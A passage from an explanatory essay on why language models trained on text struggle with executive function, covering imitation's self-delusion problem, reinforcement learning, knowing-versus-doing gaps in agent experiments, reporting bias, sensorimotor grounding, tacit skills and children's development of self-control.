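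Now the system has to play, with no information about where the prize is. It follows the expert's frequencies and happens to choose the left door. In the records, the prize was behind the left door every time the expert chose it, so the system assigns probability one to finding the prize there, although the true probability is still one half.

Let θ be the location of the prize and a the door opened. The system has calculated P(θ | a), the probability of a location given that the expert took the action. By Bayes' rule, this is

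P(θ = left | a = left) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

where the 1 and the 0 are the chances that the expert would open the left door if the prize were on the left or on the right. There is nothing wrong with this as an inference about the expert, whose choice gives away what they know. But the system's own choice gives away nothing, since it would have been just as likely to pick the left door if the prize had been on the right. The quantity it needs is P(θ | do(a)), where "do" means that something other than the expert's usual process set the action:

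P(θ = left | do(a = left)) = ½

In Ortega and colleagues' words, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

Observing the effect of its action doesn't necessarily correct the copier's mistake. If it opens the left door and finds no prize, it is in a situation that never occurs in the records, because the expert never opened the wrong door. Bayes' rule applied to the records then gives zero divided by zero. A person would go straight to the other door, but the records contain no example of doing that. The copier's false certainty has led it into an unfamiliar situation, where errors accumulate.

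Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that it's tacos, and then says cheeseburgers again. A model trained on repair reports could make the same kind of mistake. People who write these reports have usually looked inside the machine, but the model might write that a fuse has blown because fuses often do, and then continue as if someone had checked. This may partly explain why agents sometimes repeat their own mistakes on long tasks.

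The problem disappears if the copier can see everything the expert relied on. If the records had included the prize's location, the expert's choice would have added no information about it. The problem also shrinks when the situation contains enough clues to make the hidden facts fairly obvious, as it often does. It is therefore less serious for a model that copies a programmer and can read the same files than for one that copies a doctor and cannot examine the patient.

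### Learning to experiment from records

If the missing facts are available somewhere, a system could look for them, but it is not obvious that records could teach it to do so. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn which things go together but cannot reason about actions and experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this claim in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*.

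Lampinen and colleagues built a simple world of five variables, A to E, with a new pattern of causes and effects in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used its findings to choose the best action. A second program, the learner, was trained only to copy the expert's actions. In its training data, D never had any effect on E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the learner act for itself in worlds where D was the main influence on E. It ran the experiments, found the new link and used it to earn close to the maximum reward.

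The learner could also have earned some reward with simpler tricks, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E so far. But its choices matched the optimal strategy significantly better than they matched any of the tricks the researchers checked. In another version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner experimented on just those five, even when it had never encountered that combination in training.

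In a harder task, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features determined the reward. The learner was not told which, but could change an object's features to find out. For this task, it also had to predict explanations during training, such as that an object was correct because it was the only square one, and it learned much less readily without them.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the hidden feature was something such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then handle a new case where the hidden feature was texture, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

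The training data therefore had to show an expert intervening, observing the results and using them to reach a goal, in many different worlds. For the harder tasks, it also had to include explanations of why things had worked. The learner then had to be able to intervene in a new world itself, because no amount of training could teach it what caused what there.

The expert in these demonstrations also didn't know the answer in advance, which probably matters a great deal. Its choice of experiments contained no secret information about the world, and by the time it went for the goal, everything it relied on was in the record. The expert with the two doors, by contrast, already knew where the prize was. So records of people finding things out are safer for training an actor than records of people who already know.

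Plenty of text, such as lab notebooks and saved terminal sessions, usefully records what people did and what happened as a result. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental evidence, not mere observations, for someone who reads the paper instead of running the experiment.

The experiments refute the claim that passive training can never produce a strategy for active learning. They don't measure how good a strategy training on ordinary text produces. The worlds had few variables and few possible experiments, and the learners had a practically unlimited supply of near-perfect demonstrations. Lampinen and colleagues expect systems with some active training to develop more robust strategies than purely passive systems do.

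### One round of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning supplies that active training. Here is what one round might look like for a model that is learning to fix software.

1. Developers choose a project with a known bug and a set of tests that will pass only once the bug is gone.
2. The model works on the bug as an agent, issuing commands and receiving the results, until it submits a fix or runs out of turns.
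3. The program runs the tests. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.
4. The same model attempts the same bug several more times. There is some randomness in its outputs, so the attempts differ. Suppose that two out of eight succeed. The average reward is 0.25, which puts each success 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the outputs in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences.
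6. The adjusted model goes on to another bug.

Learning from its own actions directly addresses a model's accumulating errors, because the model trains only on situations it got itself into. If it opens the wrong file but recovers and fixes the bug, the algorithm reinforces the recovery along with everything else in that attempt. An expert's records might not include such a recovery, because the expert would have opened the right file.

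The effect on the self-evidence problem is less direct. Ortega and colleagues note that standard reinforcement learning avoids the mistake because it treats an action as something the system selects rather than a random event to draw conclusions from. But a language model's earlier outputs are still in its input, in the same form as text that an informed person might have written. Unless trusting those outputs lowers its reward, training will not discourage the model from doing so.

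In the game with two doors and one attempt, a model that is wrongly certain of its choice wins half the time, as does a model that knows it is guessing, so rewarding wins does not correct the false certainty. If the model could look through a keyhole first, it would win every time it looked, and training would make looking more common. This would happen only if the model sometimes looked to begin with, because the algorithm can only reinforce what the model has tried.

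The same limitation makes reinforcement learning inefficient. If all eight attempts at a task fail, none scores above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score only from 11.2% to 11.6%, and the larger model's from 7.7% to 8.2%. The comparison with copying is uneven, since reinforcement learning used 293 tasks and copying drew on a pool of 2,338. Still, the results are consistent with Patel's view that imitation has to make a model capable enough to benefit from practice.

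### Knowing the right choice and failing to make it

Sutton argues that language models don't know what their actions will bring about. Some experiments have found a different fault, in which a model works out the right action but takes another. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this using a game with several buttons. Each button gives a random reward around an average the player doesn't know. A player with 50 presses has to try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many presses on bad ones.

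A standard method for such games, known as UCB (upper confidence bound), calculates a score for each button. The score is the button's average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely pressed. The player then presses the button with the highest score. Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. But even when the calculation was correct, it picked the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time and the button that its own calculation recommended only 21% of the time. (The paper's introduction puts the first figure at 64%.)

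This looks a lot like the adults in Duncan's experiment who could explain the plus and minus signs and disregarded them anyway.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on smaller versions of Gemma 2. The model with 2 billion parameters strongly tended to choose whichever action appeared most often in its input, even if that action earned little reward, which they suspect is a by-product of pretraining. The table shows how its behaviour changed. The tic-tac-toe scores run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

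| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the most frequent action in the input, after 0–10 repetitions | 70% | 35% |
| Average tic-tac-toe score against a random player | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Average tic-tac-toe score against a strong search program | −0.95 | 0.0 |

The share of buttons the model tried also rose by 12%, and adding a small reward for pressing an untried button raised it further. These large gains in the quality of its choices are only indirect evidence about the gap between knowing and doing, because the 87% and 21% come from the 27-billion-parameter model and the training was on smaller ones.

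*PaperGuide* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a similar game with three options. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, followed correct reasoning with the correct action 41.6% of the time. PaperGuide-7B, which was trained as an agent for reading research papers, did so 50.3% of the time. But both models reasoned correctly in fewer than 17% of steps, so incorrect reasoning was a much bigger problem for them than failing to act on correct reasoning.

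A model can also close the gap without practice, by copying recorded games. When Schmied and colleagues trained a model to copy 32,000 games played by the UCB method, it did about as well as UCB. The theory of imitation predicts that copying should work here, because UCB always does the same thing in the same situation and relies only on past payouts, which are also available to the model.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training more closely. Both produced models that performed about as well as UCB, even in games six times as long as those in training. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better when the payouts followed a different kind of distribution. But models trained either way were more likely than untrained ones to permanently abandon a good option after a few unlucky results. Giving up early works well on average but occasionally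 goes very badly, so a training method that rewards average performance can encourage it.

Another remedy is to let the model reason before it acts. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognize that a task requires an external tool and whether they then use it. A version of the large model Qwen3-235B without extended reasoning judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than it judged wrongly but acted correctly, by 42.58 percentage points. For the version that reasons at length first, the difference was 1.96 points.

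Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a smaller effect in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to fetch a key and get through a locked door in a small grid. The researchers used its internal activity to estimate its belief about where it was, and its moves to estimate which positions it valued. They then calculated how much value it lost by not choosing the move these estimates favoured. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still moved into the wall.

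The estimates of the model's position became less precise after reasoning, so better knowledge of its position doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The exact figures deserve some caution, because before reasoning the estimated values predicted the model's moves only 29.2% of the time, barely better than guessing among four directions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a similar gap in strategic games, both in beliefs decoded from inside the network and in beliefs the model stated.

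Larger models have a version of the problem too. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) put four models in charge of ordering stock for a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Demand could surge, a supplier could start to fail or a port could clog, and the models had to infer these events from noisy weekly reports. They could ship goods by sea in three weeks for $4 a unit or fly them in for $15, and each missed sale cost $20. Each week they also had to write an assessment of the situation.

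Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each identified 84–88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Deb and Krishnan scored the models' results on a scale where 0 is the performance of a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 is that of a statistical program working from the same weekly reports. The models scored between −0.23 and 0.62. Two did worse than the simple rule, even though they spotted problems slightly faster than the other two.

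The two weakest models ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had correctly diagnosed a problem. Their records suggest they overreacted, spending more on protection than it was worth. This is not quite the fault Schmied and colleagues found, since recognizing that a port is clogged is different from knowing how many units to fly in. The statistical program also had the exact probabilities of each problem starting and ending, while the models had only a general description. That could explain why the models did worse than the program, but not why two of them would have saved money by ignoring the warnings.

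## What writing leaves out about bodies, skills and failed attempts

How well a system can learn from records how to act depends on what people wrote down. People seldom write about what everyone knows, what it is like to sense and move, skills they can't explain, or the mistakes and second thoughts behind finished work. Only the missing mistakes and second thoughts seem to matter much for executive function. The other gaps mostly concern knowledge of the physical world, which text covers better than one might expect.

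### Facts too obvious to mention

In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. A system that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would estimate that murder is about four times as common as breathing. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term "reporting bias" for this mismatch between the world and what people write about it.

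They give two main reasons for it. People leave out what the reader already knows, in line with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. People also write about what interests them. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled, but the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

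Writing leaves out some of what toddlers learn by moving around, such as that they can't grab something out of reach or walk through a wall. But people often reveal their assumptions indirectly. For example, "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break.

Colour is a convenient way to test whether language models can overcome reporting bias. In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", presumably because nobody needs to be told that a banana is yellow. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how often 521 everyday objects come in each of 11 colours, and compared their answers with predictions from models trained only on text. The predictions correlated more closely with the colour counts in books (about 0.63) than with people's answers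 (0.40 to 0.43). Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits training on text.

That conclusion did not hold for larger models. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the same test on models with up to 540 billion parameters. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books gives the right answer 44% of the time, and the best of the earlier models scored 43%. The largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM scored 82% and 81% with five worked examples in the prompt, and 71% and 53% without them. Of the ten PaLM errors Liu and colleagues describe, only one, giving red as the colour of picnic baskets, was a clear mistake.

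Larger models may do better because they use longer passages. In a recipe, the instruction "wait until the green bananas turn yellow" contains the pair "green bananas", but anyone who understands the whole sentence learns that ripe bananas are yellow.

Reporting bias can distort facts that a planner needs, as well as facts like the colour of a banana, which have nothing to do with executive function. In the web text, "was late" is 15 times as common as "was on time", and a planner who took that ratio as the real rate of lateness would leave for the airport far too early. The colour results give some reason to expect large models to correct for this too, although judging how long a job will take is harder than naming a colour.

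### Sensation and movement

The best-known measurement of what text leaves out about the body comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked four models to rate 4,442 English words and compared the results with ratings from more than 4,000 people. Some ratings were of features such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others were of how much people experience a thing through each sense or part of the body, for example a flower by smelling it or with movements of the torso. The models tended to reply that they had no body, so the researchers changed "you" in the questions to "human beings".

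An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives correlations for two OpenAI models. A correlation of 1 would mean the model ranked the words in the same order as people did.

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, size and other non-bodily features (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
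| Movements of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 |

People also disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked, for every model and feature, whether the model agreed with a person as closely as two people agreed with each other. The models did no worse than people in 16 of 28 comparisons for non-bodily features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six successes on the senses and movement were GPT-4's.

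Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the especially poor results on movement. People may describe movements less often than sensations, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having moved. The first is plausible as a case of reporting bias. A writer can say "She opened the door" without mentioning the grip, the turn of the wrist or the shift in weight, because readers have opened doors themselves.

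GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 was trained only on text. The more closely human raters related a feature to vision, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement across features. The figure was 26% in the same comparison between Google's Gemini, which was trained on images, and its text-only PaLM. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that images help, and that the benefit spreads to related features such as touch.

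But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and OpenAI has published few details. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. If so, better training on text can produce much of the improvement they attribute to images.

The low scores also don't necessarily mean that the information is missing from text. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on human sensory and motor ratings and tested it on other words. The correlation between the model's pattern of word similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings reached 0.58 on English words and also improved on movement, which its training had not covered.

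The model had no more experience of a body after this training than before. It seems to have already known a good deal about how people experience these things, and to have learned from the ratings how to express that knowledge on the scale. The skill was fairly narrow, though. Training on sensory knowledge in a question-and-answer format barely improved the model's ratings.

Other studies find that models can learn a lot about the senses from text. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave GPT models written descriptions of pairs of stimuli, such as the frequencies of two tones, and asked how similar a person would find them. The best correlations with human judgments were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.84 for colour, but only 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a violin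 sound different from a flute. The models reproduced the colour wheel and treated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do. They could not have memorized the human judgments of pitch, because the researchers collected that data for the study.

These results are also evidence against crediting images too much. GPT-4 beat the average of the other models by 0.15 on colour, but it also beat them by 0.16 on pitch, which pictures can hardly teach. When the researchers showed GPT-4 the colours themselves, the correlation was 0.77, slightly lower than the 0.79 it reached from the colours' names.

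Text can also teach a model where places are on a map. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that they could estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a text-only model. Wang, Isola and Cheung found in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) that telling a text-only model to "see" or "hear" makes its internal representations more similar to those of systems trained on images or sound.

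People born blind also learn a good deal about vision from language. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which blind people's concepts of colour resemble those of sighted people. *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* describes brain research indicating that blind and sighted people share a system of colour knowledge that comes from language, and that sighted people have a second one that comes from seeing.

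So text leaves out less about the senses than the first results suggested, but some gap remains. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that 21 models, including frontier ones, still differ consistently from people in the properties they associate with abstract concepts. Taste, timbre and movement seem hardest to recover from text. This gap might make a model's description of a wine unconvincing, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model lose track of a goal.

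### The moving-dot test

If a person walks in the dark with small lights on their joints, anyone watching can see that the dots are a person walking. In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) gave a model that can process images a slightly rotated still image of such dots, and it responded that the picture seemed to be a constellation. Google's Gemini 2.0 failed to recognize the figures even when the researchers exaggerated the limbs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, but small rotations could still make it fail. UCLA Health's press release about the paper, *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, reports that even the best models failed when the figure was rotated 20 degrees.

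*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, which used 228 clips of moving dots made from recordings of people doing things such as dancing, mopping a floor or shaking hands. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to choose the right description from three options. On average, they were right 38% of the time when the clip showed one person and 35% when it showed two people interacting. Guessing would give 33%, and two human volunteers scored about 93%.

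According to a UCLA Health press release, the researchers think people pass because they have spent a lifetime moving their own bodies. But the release also says that even newborns, who have never walked, recognize the dots as human. Evolution is a more likely source of their ability.

The models may also have failed simply because they received so little of each clip, only eight consecutive frames at 128 by 128 pixels. At an ordinary video rate of 30 frames a second, eight frames last about a quarter of a second, which may be too short to distinguish mopping from sweeping. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that using so few frames may have contributed to the failure.

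A body does not seem necessary for the task. *Classifying daily activities needs posture, reconstructing them needs motion* (2026) found that static joint positions are enough to classify everyday activities accurately. A system could presumably learn these postures from pictures. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better architectures to help.

Their broader argument is more relevant to executive function. They think AI systems also need an equivalent of the body's internal signals, to track things like uncertainty and how hard the system is working. Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior authors, told UCLA Health that without internal costs, a system has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors. A sense of one's own uncertainty helps in deciding when to change strategy, but the test with the dots doesn't measure it, since a model could recognize every dancer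 and still be overconfident.

### Skills that people cannot put into words

Some knowledge is missing from text because the people who have it can't explain it. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He argued that people must be able to do some things intelligently without first consulting a rule. Consulting a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly, so if every intelligent act required it, consulting one rule would require consulting another, and so on forever.

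The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side. For a given angle of lean, the curvature needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast needs a quarter of the curvature. Few cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off.

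A language model can learn some skills that people can't explain. Most English speakers would say "a lovely little old house" and never "an old little lovely house", but few could explain why. Language models also get the order right without needing an explanation, because their training text is full of people using it. Similarly, a chess player may be unable to say why a move felt right, but the move is still in the record of the game.

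Whether a system can learn a skill from text therefore depends on whether text records the performance, not on whether the performer could explain it. The small movements that keep a cyclist upright almost never get into text, and neither do the tongue movements in Sutton's example of teaching a child to say "Paris". For these skills, a system needs another source of data, such as recordings of movement or practice with its own body. Xu and colleagues' results on movement don't measure this gap, because knowing that people kick with their feet is different from being able to kick.

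Executive function includes unspoken skills too. An experienced programmer may sense that a line of investigation won't help and drop it after ten minutes, while a beginner would spend all afternoon on it. The programmer might struggle to explain this judgment. A model could still learn it from examples, as it learns the order of adjectives, but only if the text includes abandoned investigations.

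### Dead ends and second thoughts

Published work usually leaves out failed attempts. A mathematician might spend three weeks on a problem, try five approaches and publish two pages about the one that worked. Those pages leave out the other four approaches and how long it took to give up on each. The ideas in two neighbouring sentences may have come two weeks apart, but the reader can't tell.

People leave these things out for good reasons. Most readers want the proof, not the story of how somebody found it, and few authors like to publicise their failures. In 2014, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits reported what had happened to 221 social science experiments from the same research programme. Experiments with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found no effect. Most of the difference arose before any journal was involved, because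 researchers were 60 points more likely to write up strong results.

Everyday writing shows hints of the same bias. Most races have more losers than winners, but Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" more than six times as often as "lost the race". This ratio exaggerates the bias somewhat, because a runner who comes fifth is more likely to write "I came fifth" than "I lost the race".

These omissions affect each part of executive function. Cognitive flexibility is easiest to see when someone abandons a plan, and a final draft usually leaves that moment out. Much of what a writer holds in working memory never reaches the page. Inhibition is perhaps the worst case, because it often means not producing something. A furious email might end up in a training set if its writer sends it, but if they reread it and delete it, their self-control leaves no text for a model to learn from.

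Training on finished work also encourages the false certainty that Ortega and colleagues described. By the time the mathematician writes "we argue by induction", they know that induction works. A network that outputs the same words may continue as if someone had checked that induction works, which would make it slow to detect that the proof is failing.

Many texts do record failed attempts and hesitation, however. In a bug tracker, a website where programmers discuss faults in their software, a developer might propose a cause, test it, find that it was wrong and return with a better idea nine days later. Each comment is dated, so the elapsed time is recorded too. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, including many mistakes that later editors removed. People asking for help on programming forums often list everything they have already tried. Diaries and novels describe temptation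 and hesitation at length, such as when someone writes an angry letter and never sends it.

Records like these may be especially valuable for their size, because a good bug report records the steps of someone who is still looking for the answer, like the expert in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. But real bug reports are much messier than that expert's demonstrations, and often leave out steps the person took. The share of training text that records this kind of process is unclear, partly because leading developers publish little about their data.

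Reinforcement learning can supply some of the failed attempts that writing leaves out, because a model that practises fixing bugs makes mistakes and recovers from them. It is less useful for learning when to delete an angry email instead of sending it, because there is no automated test for whether deleting it was the right choice.

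## How children acquire executive function

Deleting an angry email instead of sending it takes self-control, which people develop over most of two decades. In those years they also learn to crawl, talk and get on with other people, while the front part of their brain slowly matures. Because all of this happens together, it is hard to tell what self-control depends on.

### From five months to twenty years

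*Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (Ramos, Pereira and Baptista, 2026) places the first signs of executive function at about five or six months. Infants of that age have a rudimentary working memory and can sometimes avoid looking at a distraction. By 12 months, they can find a hidden toy after a delay of up to 10 seconds. At 18 months, they pick the correct hiding place out of four about 75% of the time.

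Between the ages of two and five, children learn to follow a rule and then to switch to a new one. *The Relation Between Fine Motor Skills and Executive Function in Two-Year-Old Children* (Rooney and Claxton, 2026) describes a tablet game in which a child first puts big elephants in a big box and little elephants in a little box. In the "silly game" that follows, the big elephants go in the little box. The child needs working memory to remember the new rule, inhibition to resist the obvious match, and cognitive flexibility to drop the old rule. Most five-year-olds can make the switch, but the three-year-olds Diamond describes still follow the old sorting rule even when they can state the new one.

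Executive function continues to improve through adolescence. Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023), in *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, combined four datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35. Scores rose quickly between ages 10 and 15 and levelled off between 18 and 20. Complex planning may take longer to mature. *The longitudinal development of social and executive functions in late adolescence* cites a meta-analysis in which planning was still improving between late adolescence and early adulthood.

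The brain's frontal connections mature over a similar period. At around 6 to 8 months, the long nerve fibres there begin to acquire myelin, a fatty coating that speeds up signals, and frontal pathways are still changing rapidly between about 17 and 25. This is roughly the 20 years Mumford has in mind when he compares language models to people without a frontal lobe. The timing doesn't show whether the maturing connections produce new abilities or result from practice, because infants start to crawl at about the same time as the myelin appears, and practice can change the brain.

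### Why infants search in the wrong place

Much of what psychologists know about executive function in the first year comes from the A-not-B task. Infants between 8 and 12 months old often watch an experimenter hide a toy at location B and still reach for location A, where they have usually found it at least twice.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who devised the task, thought that these infants did not yet understand that objects exist independently of anything the infants do. In his view, they took the toy to be something that turns up when they reach for A. But infants usually reach correctly if they can do so immediately, and the error appears when they have to wait a few seconds. This is hard to reconcile with Piaget's explanation, because waiting shouldn't matter to an infant who has the wrong idea of what an object is.

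Diamond argues that, to reach correctly, an infant has to remember the new location and hold back a reach that has just been rewarded. She found that the longest delay after which infants still reached correctly grew by about two seconds a month between 7½ and 12 months. Some infants looked at the new location, B, while reaching for the old one, A. Monkeys with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, make the same mistake after similar delays, which suggests that infants improve as this region matures.

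Esther Thelen and Linda Smith proposed a third account, which explains the error without a separate controller. Each reach leaves a trace that makes the next reach in the same direction more likely, and this habit competes with the fading memory of seeing the toy go to B. They and their colleagues found that infants made the error even when the experimenter hid no toy and only picked up lids and put them down. Standing an infant up between the A and B trials reduced the error, which is easier to explain if the error comes from a habit of reaching while seated than if it comes from a false belief about objects.

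A simplified version of their model shows why the accounts are hard to tell apart. Suppose that seeing the toy go to B gives B a pull of 1, which halves every two seconds, and that earlier reaches give A a constant pull of 0.4. After t seconds, the pull of B is

2^(−t/2)

This drops below 0.4 after about 2.6 seconds, and the infant will reach for A after any longer delay. The infant can manage 5.3 seconds if memory fades half as fast, or 4.6 seconds if memory stays the same but the habit is half as strong. An experimenter who sees only that older infants tolerate longer delays can't tell whether their memory or their inhibition has improved.

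Diamond's account and Thelen and Smith's both include a fading memory and a practised reach, but they differ on why infants improve. Diamond's explanation is that a control system in the frontal lobe matures, while Thelen and Smith argue that memory, posture and skill at reaching all change, which alters the outcome of the competition between the memory and the practised reach.

The experimenter's behaviour also affects the results. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (2013) describes an experiment in which infants made far fewer errors when the experimenter communicated with them less. Infants may take eye contact and a cheerful voice as a sign that they are being taught where the toy belongs. Ramos and colleagues found 56 procedures in 53 papers on the task, with different delays and rules for when to switch to B. The age at which infants "pass" therefore depends partly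 on how researchers run the test.

### Control of movement and control of thought

In her 2016 doctoral thesis, *Infants in Control*, the psychologist Janna Gottwald suggests that the control people need to pursue long-term goals grows out of the control they need for simple movements. She contrasts the planning needed to finish a doctoral thesis with the planning needed to reach for a cup of coffee. Both direct action towards a goal, but over very different stretches of time. Reaching takes some planning because the hand has to open and slow down before it gets to the cup.

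If so, toddlers who plan their reaches well should also do well on tests of executive function. *An Embodied Account of Early Executive-Function Development* (Gottwald et al., 2016) tested this with 18-month-olds. Uppsala University's *Young children with good motor control are faster learners* (2016) reports that 70 children put a toy into a large box nearby or a smaller one further away, while cameras tracked their movements. Toddlers reach in a series of spurts, speeding up and slowing down in each one. The researchers measured planning by the top speed of the first spurt, since a child who has judged the distance well can cover more of it in one go.

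The children also did three tests of executive function:

- An experimenter put a sparkly toy within reach and told the child not to touch it. The maximum wait was 30 seconds, and the average child lasted 7.
- The child had to find a toy hidden in one of four drawers, which tested working memory.
- The child could see a toy through a transparent lid but had to press a button to open it. Most children tried to grab the toy through the lid.

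Children who planned their reaches better tended to wait longer and do better with the drawers. The researchers found no such link for the transparent lid, although that test seems closest to what the theory is about, since the child has to give up a direct movement for an indirect one.

The results are not the "strong argument" for sports and active play in preschool that Gottwald calls them in Uppsala University's article, because the researchers did not change how much any child moved. A child who is generally ahead for their age, or who slept well the night before, might do better at both reaching and waiting.

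Other studies have also found links, but not always the same ones. Rooney and Claxton tested 33 two-year-olds on their elephant game and on two kinds of hand skill. After allowing for age, scores on the game correlated at 0.43 with scores on tasks such as stacking blocks and copying shapes. The correlation with grasping was 0.30, which was not statistically significant in a group this small.

*Associations between Gross and Fine Motor Skills, Physical Activity, Executive Function* reports on a large British study that followed children from infancy. Infants with better gross motor skills, such as sitting and walking, responded faster on a spatial working memory test at age 11, but fine motor skills showed no such link. However, the test involved dragging squares across a screen, so it partly measured how well the children could move.

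One result is the opposite of what we would expect if thought grows out of movement. In *Emerging Executive Functioning and Motor Development in Infants*, St. John, Estes and colleagues (2016) gave the A-not-B task to 174 one-year-olds, most of whom had an older sibling with autism. Infants with lower fine motor scores did better on the measure of working memory, and gross motor scores made no significant difference. This may not hold for infants in general.

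The links are probably not just a side effect of tests that require children to use their hands. *Predicting the Development of Executive Functions in Preschool Age* (Scionti, Ceruti and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review that found about equally strong links when children answered in words. A shared cause, such as how quickly a child's brain processes information, could still explain the links.

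Experiments that increase children's physical activity are better evidence of cause. In 2017, Celia Álvarez-Bueno and colleagues combined 36 studies of physical activity programmes for children and adolescents. The programmes improved core executive functions by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, which would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The estimated benefit was 0.26 for inhibition and attention, 0.14 for working memory and 0.11 for cognitive flexibility, though the estimate for cognitive flexibility was uncertain enough that there may be no effect.

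Moving more probably helps executive function a little. But most of these children could already run and follow rules, and exercise could help them through fitness or better sleep. A small benefit from a school sports programme is therefore weak evidence that infants develop executive function by reaching and crawling.

### What crawling teaches

Crawling provides a better test, because infants of the same age differ a lot in whether they can do it. In 1986, Horobin and Acredolo reported that infants with more experience of moving around were better at searching at B. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* describes a 1988 follow-up by Kermoian and Campos, in which all the infants were 8½ months old. Some could not yet move around, some crawled on hands and knees, and some could not crawl but had used a baby-walker, a wheeled frame that lets an infant push itself along. With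 a three-second delay, 76% of the crawlers and walker users with at least nine weeks' experience searched correctly at B, compared with 13% of the infants who had never moved around by themselves.

The success of the infants in walkers suggests that the experience of moving around helps. Infants who crawl early may simply have more mature brains, but infants in walkers can get around because their parents put them in one. Their success also doesn't fit the idea that the benefit comes from learning to control one's limbs, since pushing a walker takes much less coordination than crawling.

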